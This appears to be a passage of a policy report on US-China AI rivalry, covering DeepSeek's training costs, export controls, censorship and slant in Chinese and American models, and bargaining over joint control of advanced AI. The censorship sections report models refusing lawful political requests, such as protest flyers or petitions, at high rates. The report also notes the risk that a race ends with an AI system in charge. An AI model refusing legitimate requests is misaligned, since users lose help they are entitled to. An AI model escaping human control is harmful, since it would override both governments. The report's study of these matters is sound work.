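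**Transferring data during calculation.** With experts spread over many servers, V3 needed about as much time to move data as to calculate. If each takes an hour, doing one after the other takes two hours, while doing both at once takes one. DeepSeek's software overlapped the two almost completely, but it had to reserve 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication.

The last method was only partly a response to the American limit on data transfer. The limit slowed the connections between chips inside a server, but most of the delay came from the connections between servers, which were slower still and which Nvidia had not slowed for China. Engineers with unrestricted H100s would have had much of the same problem.

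DeepSeek built R1 from V3, improving its reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours the successful ones. For example, the model might write eight answers to a maths problem, and a program might find that two are correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the two correct answers more likely, since they are 0.75 above average, and the six wrong ones less likely, since they are 0.25 below. Because DeepSeek compared answers with their group's average, it didn't need a second large model to estimate how good each answer was.

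*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, puts R1's reasoning on a par with that of OpenAI's o1. Developers' own test results deserve some caution, but Wang, who had no obvious reason to flatter DeepSeek, said that Scale AI's tests also showed R1 matching or beating the top American models.

### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated V3's training cost by multiplying the hours that its chips ran by an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour.

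| Stage of training | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Training to follow instructions and reason | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The number of chip-hours DeepSeek reported for training V3 is plausible, though some experts called the company's claims exaggerated or false, according to Fortune. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so V3 needed 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in 2,664,000 chip-hours, each H800 had to perform about 340 trillion operations a second. That is around a third of the chip's rated speed with 16-bit numbers, which good engineers regularly achieve. With 2,048 chips, the whole job took about 57 days.

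The total covers only the final training run. DeepSeek's report excludes the cost of earlier research and of experiments with designs, methods and data. The total also omits salaries and the cost of developing the R1-type model whose answers DeepSeek used to improve V3's reasoning. The company later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, again assuming $2 per GPU-hour and excluding the research behind it.

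Rent also understates what a company must spend before it can start. If an H800 cost $30,000, the 2,048 chips alone would cost about $61 million. High-Flyer had spent around three times that on its first data centres. The fair comparison for the $5.6 million is therefore with the computing cost of another model's final training run, which American companies rarely publish. Comparing it with an American developer's annual budget is misleading.

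### State support, private money or American research

State investment after the 2017 plan contributed little to DeepSeek's success. High-Flyer supplied the money and the chips, and a state AI fund joined the investors only in 2026. Liang spoke at a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, according to Business Recorder's *Who is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek*, but R1 came out the same day, so official attention can't explain the model. The state's clearest contribution was education. Liang studied at Zhejiang University, a public institution, and the company relied on graduates of other Chinese universities. Zhipu and Moonshot benefited more from the state through their links with Tsinghua and BAAI.

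Private money explains more, mainly because High-Flyer bought its A100s before the export controls and before ChatGPT set off a worldwide rush for chips. But Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were much richer, so money can't be the whole explanation. Liang said Chinese companies lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise talented people for original research.

Liang's explanation is plausible, but he was explaining his own company's success. With seven start-ups and several large companies competing, one was likely to come out ahead, and people would then have credited its success to the way it worked. Testing his account would require knowing whether less successful companies had given young researchers the same freedom.

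DeepSeek also built on published research, much of it American, and Liang credited Western-led technical communities with creating the field. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that Google had divided a translation model into experts in 2020, and that many papers on the technique appeared in 2024. OpenAI's o1 had shown in September 2024 that training a model to reason at length was worthwhile. OpenAI investigated whether DeepSeek had also trained on its models' outputs. DeepSeek made advances of its own, particularly in compressing memory and training with 8-bit numbers.

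Published American research helps explain how a small company could come so close to the frontier. Every developer could read those papers, but DeepSeek also had High-Flyer's chips and staff, which help explain why it got there rather than another small company. If this is right, a government that wants to preserve a lead has to worry about published research as well as a rival's subsidies, but restricting publication would also slow its own researchers.

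### Did the export controls fail?

Many commentators took R1 as proof that the controls had failed and that developers no longer needed huge numbers of advanced chips. Gregory Allen, a CSIS specialist, told the House science committee that aspects of the first claim had some merit, but he rejected the second. DeepSeek's methods make each chip more productive, and because the company published them, American developers could use them on much larger clusters. In early 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still called greater computing power a crucial advantage.

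R1 was also a poor test of a complete ban, because High-Flyer had bought its A100s before the first rule and H800s stayed legal until October 2023. Carnegie's researchers think these two factors explain why the controls had only a modest effect at first. IGCC argues that banning H800s sooner might have forced DeepSeek to use its A100s, which would have made training R1 slower and harder.

A better rule in 2022 might not have delayed V3's final training run by much. An A100 has a little under a third of the H800's rated speed with 16-bit numbers, so the run would have needed nearly nine million A100 hours. Ten thousand A100s could have finished it in about 37 days if DeepSeek kept them as busy as its H800s. That estimate is optimistic because the H800s saved time with an 8-bit floating-point format that A100s don't support. The run would also have occupied the entire cluster, leaving no chips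 for the experiments that made V3 possible. The rule would therefore have hurt DeepSeek's research more than its ability to train one model.

Liang's statements support the claim that the controls restricted DeepSeek. He said in July 2024 that the company had never lacked money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He wasn't looking for investors then, so he had little to gain by exaggerating. In the same interview he estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones for the same result, with a factor of two coming from model design and training and another factor of two from less efficient use of data. A chip shortage is more limiting for a developer that needs more computing power, though V3 suggests that DeepSeek soon closed part of the gap.

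A ban on new chip purchases lets a developer keep using the chips it already has, so the ban's effect grows as the developer tries to expand. Carnegie's researchers wrote in 2025 that a shortage of high-end chips might be delaying DeepSeek's next reasoning model. In 2026, Yicai's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* quoted minutes of an investor meeting in which Liang Wenfeng attributed all the differences in talent, models and applications to computing power. The same year, The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* published extracts from a purported transcript.

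Neither DeepSeek nor Liang had confirmed the minutes when Yicai reported on them, and Bloomberg had not verified the posts about the meeting. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, cite people familiar with the matter who said Liang suspended the next funding round partly out of frustration with online reports of his comments. This suggests he had spoken to investors about these subjects but doesn't establish his exact words. He was also asking for money, some of it for more chips, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage. The minutes mention lower Chinese investment in AI as well as American restrictions, so even if they are genuine, the controls explain only part of the gap in computing power.

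## 2023–2026: The argument that divergent values make joint control hard

DeepSeek's R1 matched the best public American model on many reasoning tests, but it often would not discuss subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. For people who doubt that Washington and Beijing could control advanced AI together, this difference matters more than the test scores. Their argument is older than R1 and has four steps:

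1. The two governments want different things from AI.
2. Advanced AI will carry out the aims of whoever controls it, and may make those aims permanent.
3. Each government therefore has reason to fear the other's safe success, meaning an advanced AI that works exactly as the rival intended.
4. A government with this fear will not share decisions about advanced AI with its rival.

The fear in step 3 is known as enmity in race models. Studies of today's rules and AI models can test parts of steps 1 and 2. Step 4, a claim about bargaining, has drawn most of the objections.

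### The American and Chinese versions

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a forceful American version of this argument in June 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to let a dictator replace soldiers and police with machines that always obey, and check every citizen for disloyalty. The coups and revolts that ended earlier dictatorships would no longer be possible. He writes that the Chinese Communist Party could use this power to "enforce the Party's conception of 'truth' totally and completely".

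Aschenbrenner's case rests only partly on American values being better. He says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know which values are right, and free societies can correct their mistakes. He most fears an outcome that can't be reversed. He also thinks anyone who had the power of advanced AI would be tempted to use it, including American leaders, though he hopes the US constitutional system would restrain them.

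In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic responded to similar fears by proposing an "entente" strategy. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, partly by delaying its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use its military superiority and the promise of shared benefits to win over other countries. In a January 2026 sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that it was "deeply unclear" whether humanity's social and political systems, not just those of dictatorships, were mature enough for such power.

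American officials have often talked more about winning than about values. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a 2024 recommendation to Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, and President Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did address values, telling the Commerce Department to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points.

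The Chinese version of the argument starts from sovereignty. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government said that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their social system. It opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold others back, and it opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. Earlier that year, in *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, the foreign ministry had accused Washington of suppressing foreign competitors to keep a monopoly on technology. From Beijing's point of view, Amodei's coalition would be such an exclusive group, and an American model that answers freely about Tiananmen Square would challenge the state's authority over what its citizens read.

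Neither version depends on the American and Chinese peoples having opposite values. Aschenbrenner fears rule by the Communist Party, and Beijing fears American dominance.

### What each government requires of models

China's 2023 rules on generative AI are the clearest evidence that the two governments want different things. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a 2026 article by Pan and Xu, quotes Article 4, which requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, or that harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment before releasing a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed the required registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*.

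The internet regulator enforces these rules. Its teams have audited models, paying particular attention to their answers to politically sensitive questions. After a campaign from April to July 2025, the regulator reported that companies including 360 were blocking political and pornographic content more accurately.

The American rules are much narrower. In January 2025 Trump made it federal policy to develop AI free from "ideological bias". In July he ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of those models. It covers only government purchases, so developers can sell other models to everyone else. But a company that wants federal contracts may find it easier to change its model for all customers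 than to maintain a separate version for the government.

Both governments therefore want some influence over the politics of models. But a Chinese company that breaks the rules can lose the right to offer its service, while an American one loses the government as a customer. This difference is large, but it concerns speech and has little bearing on AI in factories and hospitals, where Chan thinks Beijing's main ambitions lie and where American aims are much the same.

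### Censorship in Chinese models

Pan and Xu asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. Many of the questions concerned people or events that Chinese censors had suppressed online. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time. Some answers were false; one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

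Pan and Xu say they can't prove that regulation caused the difference, but they tested other explanations. Changing the language mattered much less than changing from a Chinese model to an American one, but the gap should have closed in English if Chinese-language training data were the whole cause. Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 less sensitive topics, so they weren't simply worse at answering questions. The ChatGLM version in the study came out before the 2023 rules took effect and refused least of the four, but that is only one model.

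Questions about Chinese politics alone cannot show whether a model protects the Chinese government or avoids politics everywhere. To test this, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 72 lawful, nonviolent political requests and set each in China, a foreign democracy and an invented country, changing only the names of the cities and the government. The table gives the share of English-language requests that the models refused.

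| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Moonshot's Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the same request named Chinese cities.

Whether a request involved organising people affected the Chinese models' refusals more than whether it opposed the government. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in the government's favour and 42% of requests that criticised it without organising anyone. Research on Chinese social media had found a similar pattern, in which censors tolerated much criticism but deleted posts that might bring people together. The models refuse plain criticism more often than that research would suggest. They can tell the difference,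 since three of the four correctly labelled 95% of the political criticism as not mobilising anyone when asked to classify the requests.

In Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about a foreign democracy shrank from 62 percentage points to about 20, partly because the models more often deflected instead of refusing, for example by giving a heavily qualified answer. Deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English.

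Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models are unusually strict about harmful political requests in general, compared with other harmful requests. The estimated difference was 18 points. With four models from each country, it was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the two most permissive American models were excluded. The results therefore support the narrower conclusion that Chinese models restrict political activity about China in particular.

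Counting refusals can miss much of the censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found few outright refusals in DeepSeek, but sensitive material that appeared in the model's reasoning was often missing from its final answer. Pan and Xu found a higher refusal rate, 36%, probably in part because the questions and definitions of refusal differed. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Noels, Bied and colleagues asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. They found refusals or omissions in models from every region, and these mostly suited the provider's domestic audience.

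### Slant in both countries' models

A model can also answer every question and still favour one side. For *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) had two American and two Chinese models write letters, reports and other texts on 60 political issues, 30 about each country. Each model received 36,000 prompts in English and Chinese, and another model rated the stance of every text. The table, calculated from their results, gives the percentage of favourable texts minus the percentage of critical ones.

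| Model | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | +11.6 | +19.0 | −22.2 | +13.4 |
| Llama-3.3 (US) | +3.1 | +8.0 | −27.8 | −10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −5.5 | −13.6 | −18.0 | +23.2 |
| Qwen-3 (China) | −5.8 | −16.1 | −14.3 | +28.2 |

The models favoured their own countries, but the language they wrote in had a slightly larger effect overall than their country of origin. DeepSeek's model was critical of China on balance when it wrote in English, and OpenAI's was favourable to China when it wrote in Chinese. Between 43% and 67% of the texts in each group were neutral.

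These scores measure attitudes to issues, which can differ from attitudes to countries. For example, the American list includes closer cooperation between China and Russia against the United States, and a text that favours such cooperation is not pro-American.

Training data helps explain the effect of language. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes research in *Nature* that found Chinese state media in a public dataset used to train language models. After the researchers trained one of Meta's open models on 6,400 further examples of state-scripted news, its answers favoured Beijing more than the original model's did nearly 80% of the time. They also asked American models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The answer in Chinese was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time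 for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus.

Chinese restrictions also affect American models not covered by Chinese rules. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, asked ten commercial models, most of them American, for political criticism of leaders in ten countries. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. One of Anthropic's models refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Trump. Two other American models refused none of the requests, so developers can avoid such refusals.

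### From a chatbot's answers to a government's aims

This evidence gives some support to the claim that AI carries out its controller's aims. Chinese models restrict what Beijing wants restricted, and the restrictions can outlast the developer's control. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that R1's restrictions carry over to models distilled from it, or trained on its outputs.

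Evidence from American models also weakens this claim. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models flattered the Chinese leadership in Chinese because of text in their training data, though nothing suggests that either company wanted this. If developers can't fully choose a chatbot's politics, they may not be able to give a far more capable system exactly the aims they want. Each government would then have reason to worry less that the other will succeed in building a safe system with the aims it wants, and more that it will fail.

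The claim that AI could make a regime permanent is still a forecast. Censorship studies can't test it, because a model's avoidance of questions about Tiananmen Square doesn't show that AI could keep a government in power indefinitely. Surveillance is closer evidence, because it already helps the Chinese state find dissenters, but Aschenbrenner's scenario also requires obedient machines to replace police and soldiers.

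Public opinion also differs, though the difference doesn't clearly reflect divergent values. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the United States said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos's online sample in China is more urban and better educated than the population. If the figures are roughly right, Beijing faces less public pressure than Washington to slow down. But the question didn't cover losing control of much more powerful systems, which people can worry about even if they like their phone's assistant.

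### Agreement without shared values

The two governments might still be able to agree on some things even if their aims were completely different. ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues made this case in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), arguing that mistrust between cultures comes more from misunderstanding, and less from fundamental disagreement, than people often suppose. Where the disagreement is real, governments can still cooperate in some areas, and can sometimes agree on a practical measure for different reasons.

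The Cold War is the usual example of rivals with different values agreeing to limit weapons. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences and froze the number of their long-range missile launchers. In 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. They still disliked each other's political systems, but both wanted to avoid a nuclear war and spend less on weapons, and those shared interests were enough for them to reach agreements.

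Shared interests aren't always enough, however. The Soviet Union also joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its programme. Soviet and American values were equally far apart in both cases, so something else must explain the different results. One obvious cause is the means of checking compliance.

The US and China would share an interest in not losing control of advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could end with an AI system in charge instead of either government. In that case, it would not matter whose values the developer had intended the system to have. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, rejects Amodei's strategy as "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests", whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. He directs this objection at people who want America to win, since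 winning would do little good if the winner then lost control of its system.

This shared interest influences policy only if both governments believe the danger is real and serious enough to justify concessions. But American officials have seen some common ground despite the disagreement about values. In a speech in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States should "harbor no illusions about the differences" between the two countries. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

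### Disagreement within each government

Agencies within a government often want different things, but steps 1 and 3 treat each government as having one set of aims. China's 2023 rules became softer between draft and final version because the internet regulator's priority, political control, conflicted with economic growth. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, summed up the shift with a phrase common in party circles: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment explain that the order in which agencies sign a regulation affects their budgets and officials' careers, so the planning commission gained by signing second.

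The US government is divided too. Bessent spoke of managing shared risks. When Trump agreed to the incident channel with Xi in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Such divisions can make agreement easier, since officials responsible for technical safety may have more in common with their foreign counterparts than with colleagues who run propaganda or trade policy. They can also make an agreement less reliable, because an agency that negotiates a safety rule may later lose influence to one that wants faster development, and an American president can abandon a predecessor's policy.

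### Promises that neither side can trust

Aschenbrenner himself calls a treaty "fanciful" because "breakout" would be too easy, not because of divergent values. A state could secretly race ahead, and a lead of a few months might be decisive. In his account, the nuclear agreements of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a state that cheated by building a few more gained little. An agreement to have almost none would have been fragile, and he thinks an early agreement on AI would be similarly fragile.

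This is a commitment problem, which the political scientist James Fearon analysed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon asked why states fight when both could avoid the damage by agreeing on the likely result. His reasoning can be adapted to an AI race in which two governments compete for something worth 1. Suppose the United States has a 60% chance of winning and racing leaves each side 0.1 worse off. By racing, the United States expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and China expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any division that gives the United States between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better for both than racing, even if they want exactly opposite things.

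The two sides may fail to reach a deal if they disagree about their chances of winning. If each believes it has a 65% chance, each will demand a share of at least 0.55, and the demands add up to more than 1. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to disagree about who is stronger.

A deal can also fail because the balance will change. Suppose both governments expect an American breakthrough to raise the US chance of winning to 90%. After the breakthrough, the United States would accept nothing below 0.8. China could not rely on a US promise today to settle for 0.6, even if it was sincere, so China would have reason to race, or even attack, before the breakthrough.

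Aschenbrenner's own plan has the same weakness. Once the United States is clearly going to win, he wants it to offer China noninterference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for rules on safety and proliferation. He rejects the Chinese government's values but would still offer it this deal, so he doesn't think different values rule out every agreement. But if superintelligence gave the United States complete military dominance, nothing would force it to keep its promise of noninterference.

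The more a short lead is worth, the more serious the problem is. Fearon, whose later work Rendall and colleagues cite, doubts that even superintelligence could easily overcome a rival's countermeasures and destroy its nuclear deterrent. If he is right, a state would gain less by cheating, and an agreement would be easier to keep. Rendall and colleagues also mention that advanced AI might one day help governments monitor agreements or bind themselves to them.

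Values still matter because a government that fears its rival's rule needs more certainty about compliance before joining an agreement. Better checking can provide some of that certainty without changing anyone's values.

### Where values matter at each level of joint control

The values argument is weakest when the two countries keep separate systems and share only rules, such as a required shutdown procedure, but values could still affect how the rules define their terms. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and China's security assessments cover political content. A joint rule that required "safety testing" without defining it might therefore commit Washington to something it opposes. Negotiators could avoid this by naming the dangers to test for, such as help with biological weapons or failure to shut down.

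The main obstacle to mutual inspection is secrecy. Each government would worry that the other's inspectors were spies, even if the two countries had the same political system. Divergent values would add to the distrust and might limit what inspectors could see. For example, China would be unlikely to want Americans to study data used for censorship or surveillance. But an inspector could check how much compute a data centre uses without reading that data.

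The argument is strongest for a single system directed by both governments, because they may want different things. Requiring joint approval avoids the worst outcomes for both, but it gives each government a veto, which could leave the system useless in a crisis.

### One system with two principals

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what an efficient compromise would look like between two parties, possibly rival nations, who build one machine to act for both. Each party has its own beliefs about how the world works and its own utility function, which scores every outcome according to its aims. Critch looked for policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one party without being worse for the other, with each judging by its own beliefs.

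If the parties have the same beliefs, the solution is simple even when their aims differ greatly. They agree on a fixed weight for each party, and the machine maximises the weighted sum of their expected utilities.

If two parties' beliefs differ, giving their interests fixed weights can leave both worse off. Critch proved that a Pareto optimal machine must judge each party's interests using that party's own beliefs, and must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the machine has since observed. The party that predicts better therefore gains influence over what the machine does.

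His example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the robot's sensors will see the cake as red, and Bob is 90% sure they will see it as green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the color.

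The weights produce the same result. Suppose each party starts with a weight of 0.5 and the robot sees red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice everything then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while sharing scores (0.45 + 0.05) × 20 = 10. With both weights still at 0.5, sharing would have scored higher, at 20 to 15.

Suppose Washington and Beijing run a system together with equal initial weights. They disagree about a new technology that the system will test several times. Washington gives each test a 70% chance of success and Beijing gives it 30%, and neither changes its mind. The table shows each government's share of the total weight if the tests succeed.

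| Successful tests | Washington's share | Beijing's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 3 | 93% | 7% |

Beijing could have agreed to this arrangement in advance because it expected failures that would have increased its share. After three successes, it would have almost no influence and a strong reason to withdraw its staff or cut the power. Critch's theorem is about the best policy for a machine that will carry it out to the end. If either government can walk away, the two would face the commitment problem again inside the joint system.

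Critch points out other gaps. A policy that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal, so efficiency doesn't make a bargain fair. Each party will compare the deal with its best alternative, such as building its own system, and may exaggerate that alternative to get more weight. It may also lie about its beliefs. The theorem also assumes that each party knows exactly what the other believes and still disagrees, which is unlikely between governments that keep their intelligence secret.

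In this framework, different values are easier to handle than different beliefs because the parties can settle them by agreeing on fixed weights. That works best for things that can be divided, such as computing time or money. Taiwan's status is much harder to divide. Critch's mathematics allows the machine to settle such matters by lottery, with negotiated odds, but neither government is likely to accept a lottery over who governs Taiwan.

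## 2025–2026: New state programmes and tighter controls

In the summer of 2025, the American and Chinese governments published national AI plans 34 days apart. Each government wanted its country to develop and use AI faster. Over the next 15 months, state-backed investors bought into China's best-known model developers, and Washington loosened and then tightened restrictions on China's access to American chips. In both countries, companies still spent far more on AI than governments did.

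### AI Plus and the five-year plan

The State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. Its targets are for 70% of the country to adopt AI-powered devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) by 2027, and 90% by 2030. The 2017 plan instead set targets for China's rank in AI technology and the output of its AI industry. The new plan calls for the use of AI in almost every part of society, from factories and farms to philosophical research.

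ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* points out that these targets come with no objective measure of adoption, so nobody can check whether China meets them. If any phone with an AI assistant counts, the country could reach 70% simply by replacing old phones. The targets may still matter to officials, who can show commitment by starting programmes that fit them, much as local officials did in response to the 2017 plan.

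The National Development and Reform Commission coordinates AI Plus, whereas the science ministry led work on the 2017 plan. AI Plus deals with safety risks in a single item near the end. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who helped draft it, said the drafters agreed that a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk.

The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) is more specific about industry. According to *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (Chan, 2026), one of its major priorities is "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. It also calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome US-led export controls, especially in chips. The 2017 plan had also named chips as a weakness, but the national chip fund did little for AI processors at the time.

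Cities also help developers that are short of computing power. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of computing vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill when it rents chips from a data centre. Vouchers reach small companies that can't afford their own chips, and they bring customers to local data centres. But they don't add any chips, so during a shortage data centres may capture some of the subsidy by charging higher rents.

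### Announced funds and actual investments

AI Plus, like the 2017 plan, has no budget of its own. The central government's money comes mainly through three investment funds. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund was set up in early 2025 and has 60 billion yuan, or $8.8 billion according to Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026). The third national chip fund, launched in 2024 for chipmaking equipment and materials, has $47 billion according to Exame's *Fundo estatal da China quer liderar rodada que deve avaliar DeepSeek* (2026). The chip fund is a partner in the AI fund, so adding their totals would count some money twice.

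The largest new programme is a national venture capital guidance fund with a target of $138 billion. That averages about $7 billion a year over its planned 20 years, and the fund also covers fields other than AI. Most of the money is supposed to go to young companies, which earlier guidance funds tended to avoid.

The government has published little about what the AI fund has bought. On 19 October 2026 Wei Wei, an official at the industry ministry, told reporters that the fund had invested in a number of high-quality projects but didn't name them or say how much they had received, according to 新浪网's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026). Companies and journalists have disclosed some of the deals. The fund put around $150 million into DeepSeek. TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026) reports that the fund also joined other investors in a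 1.4 billion yuan deal for Kling, the video-generation business of the Chinese company Kuaishou. The two investments total at most 2.4 billion yuan, or 4% of the fund.

Early reports can also exaggerate the state's role in a deal. In May 2026, Tech Times described the AI fund as the lead investor in DeepSeek's first outside funding round, while Exame reported that the chip fund was negotiating to lead it. The AI fund eventually supplied about 2% of the money.

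### State stakes in DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu

State-backed investors contributed about 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan that DeepSeek raised in its second round, in October 2026, according to 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information. That is about 28 billion yuan ($4.2 billion), compared with roughly 1 billion yuan in the first round, and more than half of Acharya and Arnold's highest estimate of guidance funds' total investment in Chinese AI companies in 2018.

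The investors included the telecom companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life, and two large securities firms. Company registration records support part of this account. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) found that the second-round investors hold their shares through a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. If state-backed investors supplied 27% of the partnership's money, they indirectly own a little under 5% of DeepSeek, including China Mobile's stake of about 1.3%.

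These stakes are too small to give the state control through ownership. The AI fund's much smaller stake may matter more, because it carries voting rights. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* reports that the fund was also exempt from a rule barring other investors from selling for five years, though Reuters could not verify the terms. The label "state-backed" also covers investors with different motives. China Mobile, for example, sells cloud computing and may have commercial reasons to own part of a model developer, whether or not officials encouraged it to invest.

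The state also invested late in Moonshot. China Mobile joined a $2 billion funding round in May 2026, according to *China's Moonshot AI Raises $2 Billion at $20 Billion Valuation* (2026). In July, after the success of its model Kimi K3, the company raised another $3.5 billion. 서울신문's *‘키미 K3 흥행’ 중국 문샷AI, 투자금 5조원 끌어모았다* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists the national AI fund among the main investors. Private investors had already built both Moonshot and DeepSeek into leading developers, so these state investments can't explain the companies' rise, but they may help them buy more chips and win public customers.

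Zhipu has had closer ties to the state for longer. Several local government funds own shares in it, and NDTV Profit's *China’s OpenAI Rival Zhipu Debuts In HK After $558 Million IPO* reports that Zhipu's backers helped it win contracts from state-owned companies. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* cites sales figures from the prospectus for Zhipu's January 2026 stock-market listing. In the first nine months of 2025, telecom companies, most of them state-owned, provided 13.6% of Zhipu's revenue from systems installed on customers' own premises, and other public-sector customers provided another 29.4%.

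Chinese public bodies have therefore become important buyers of language models, which they were not before 2022. Their demand resembles the police demand that helped facial-recognition companies, but Zhipu may get much less useful data from its public customers than those companies got from the police, because public customers prefer installations on their own premises for privacy reasons.

### Public support and private spending in the United States

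The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends more than 90 steps for federal agencies, including loosening regulation, speeding up data centre construction and exporting American AI to allies. ChinaTalk finds it much more detailed than China's AI Plus about which government procedures to use, but expects American agencies to cooperate less than Chinese officials. Officials at every level in China will study AI Plus because it is a State Council document, while the American plan's sponsors still have to negotiate its recommendations with other agencies.

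Much of the federal support is permission rather than money. An order issued with the plan made it easier to build data centres on federal land, and the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for them, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Private developers are expected to pay for the buildings and chips. The government has promised more direct help with electricity. In October 2025 it announced a partnership with the owners of Westinghouse to build at least $80 billion worth of nuclear reactors, though the reactors will take years to supply any power.

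In November 2025, Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI for scientific research. He told the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, where researchers can train models and use AI agents to run experiments. The order itself provided no new money.

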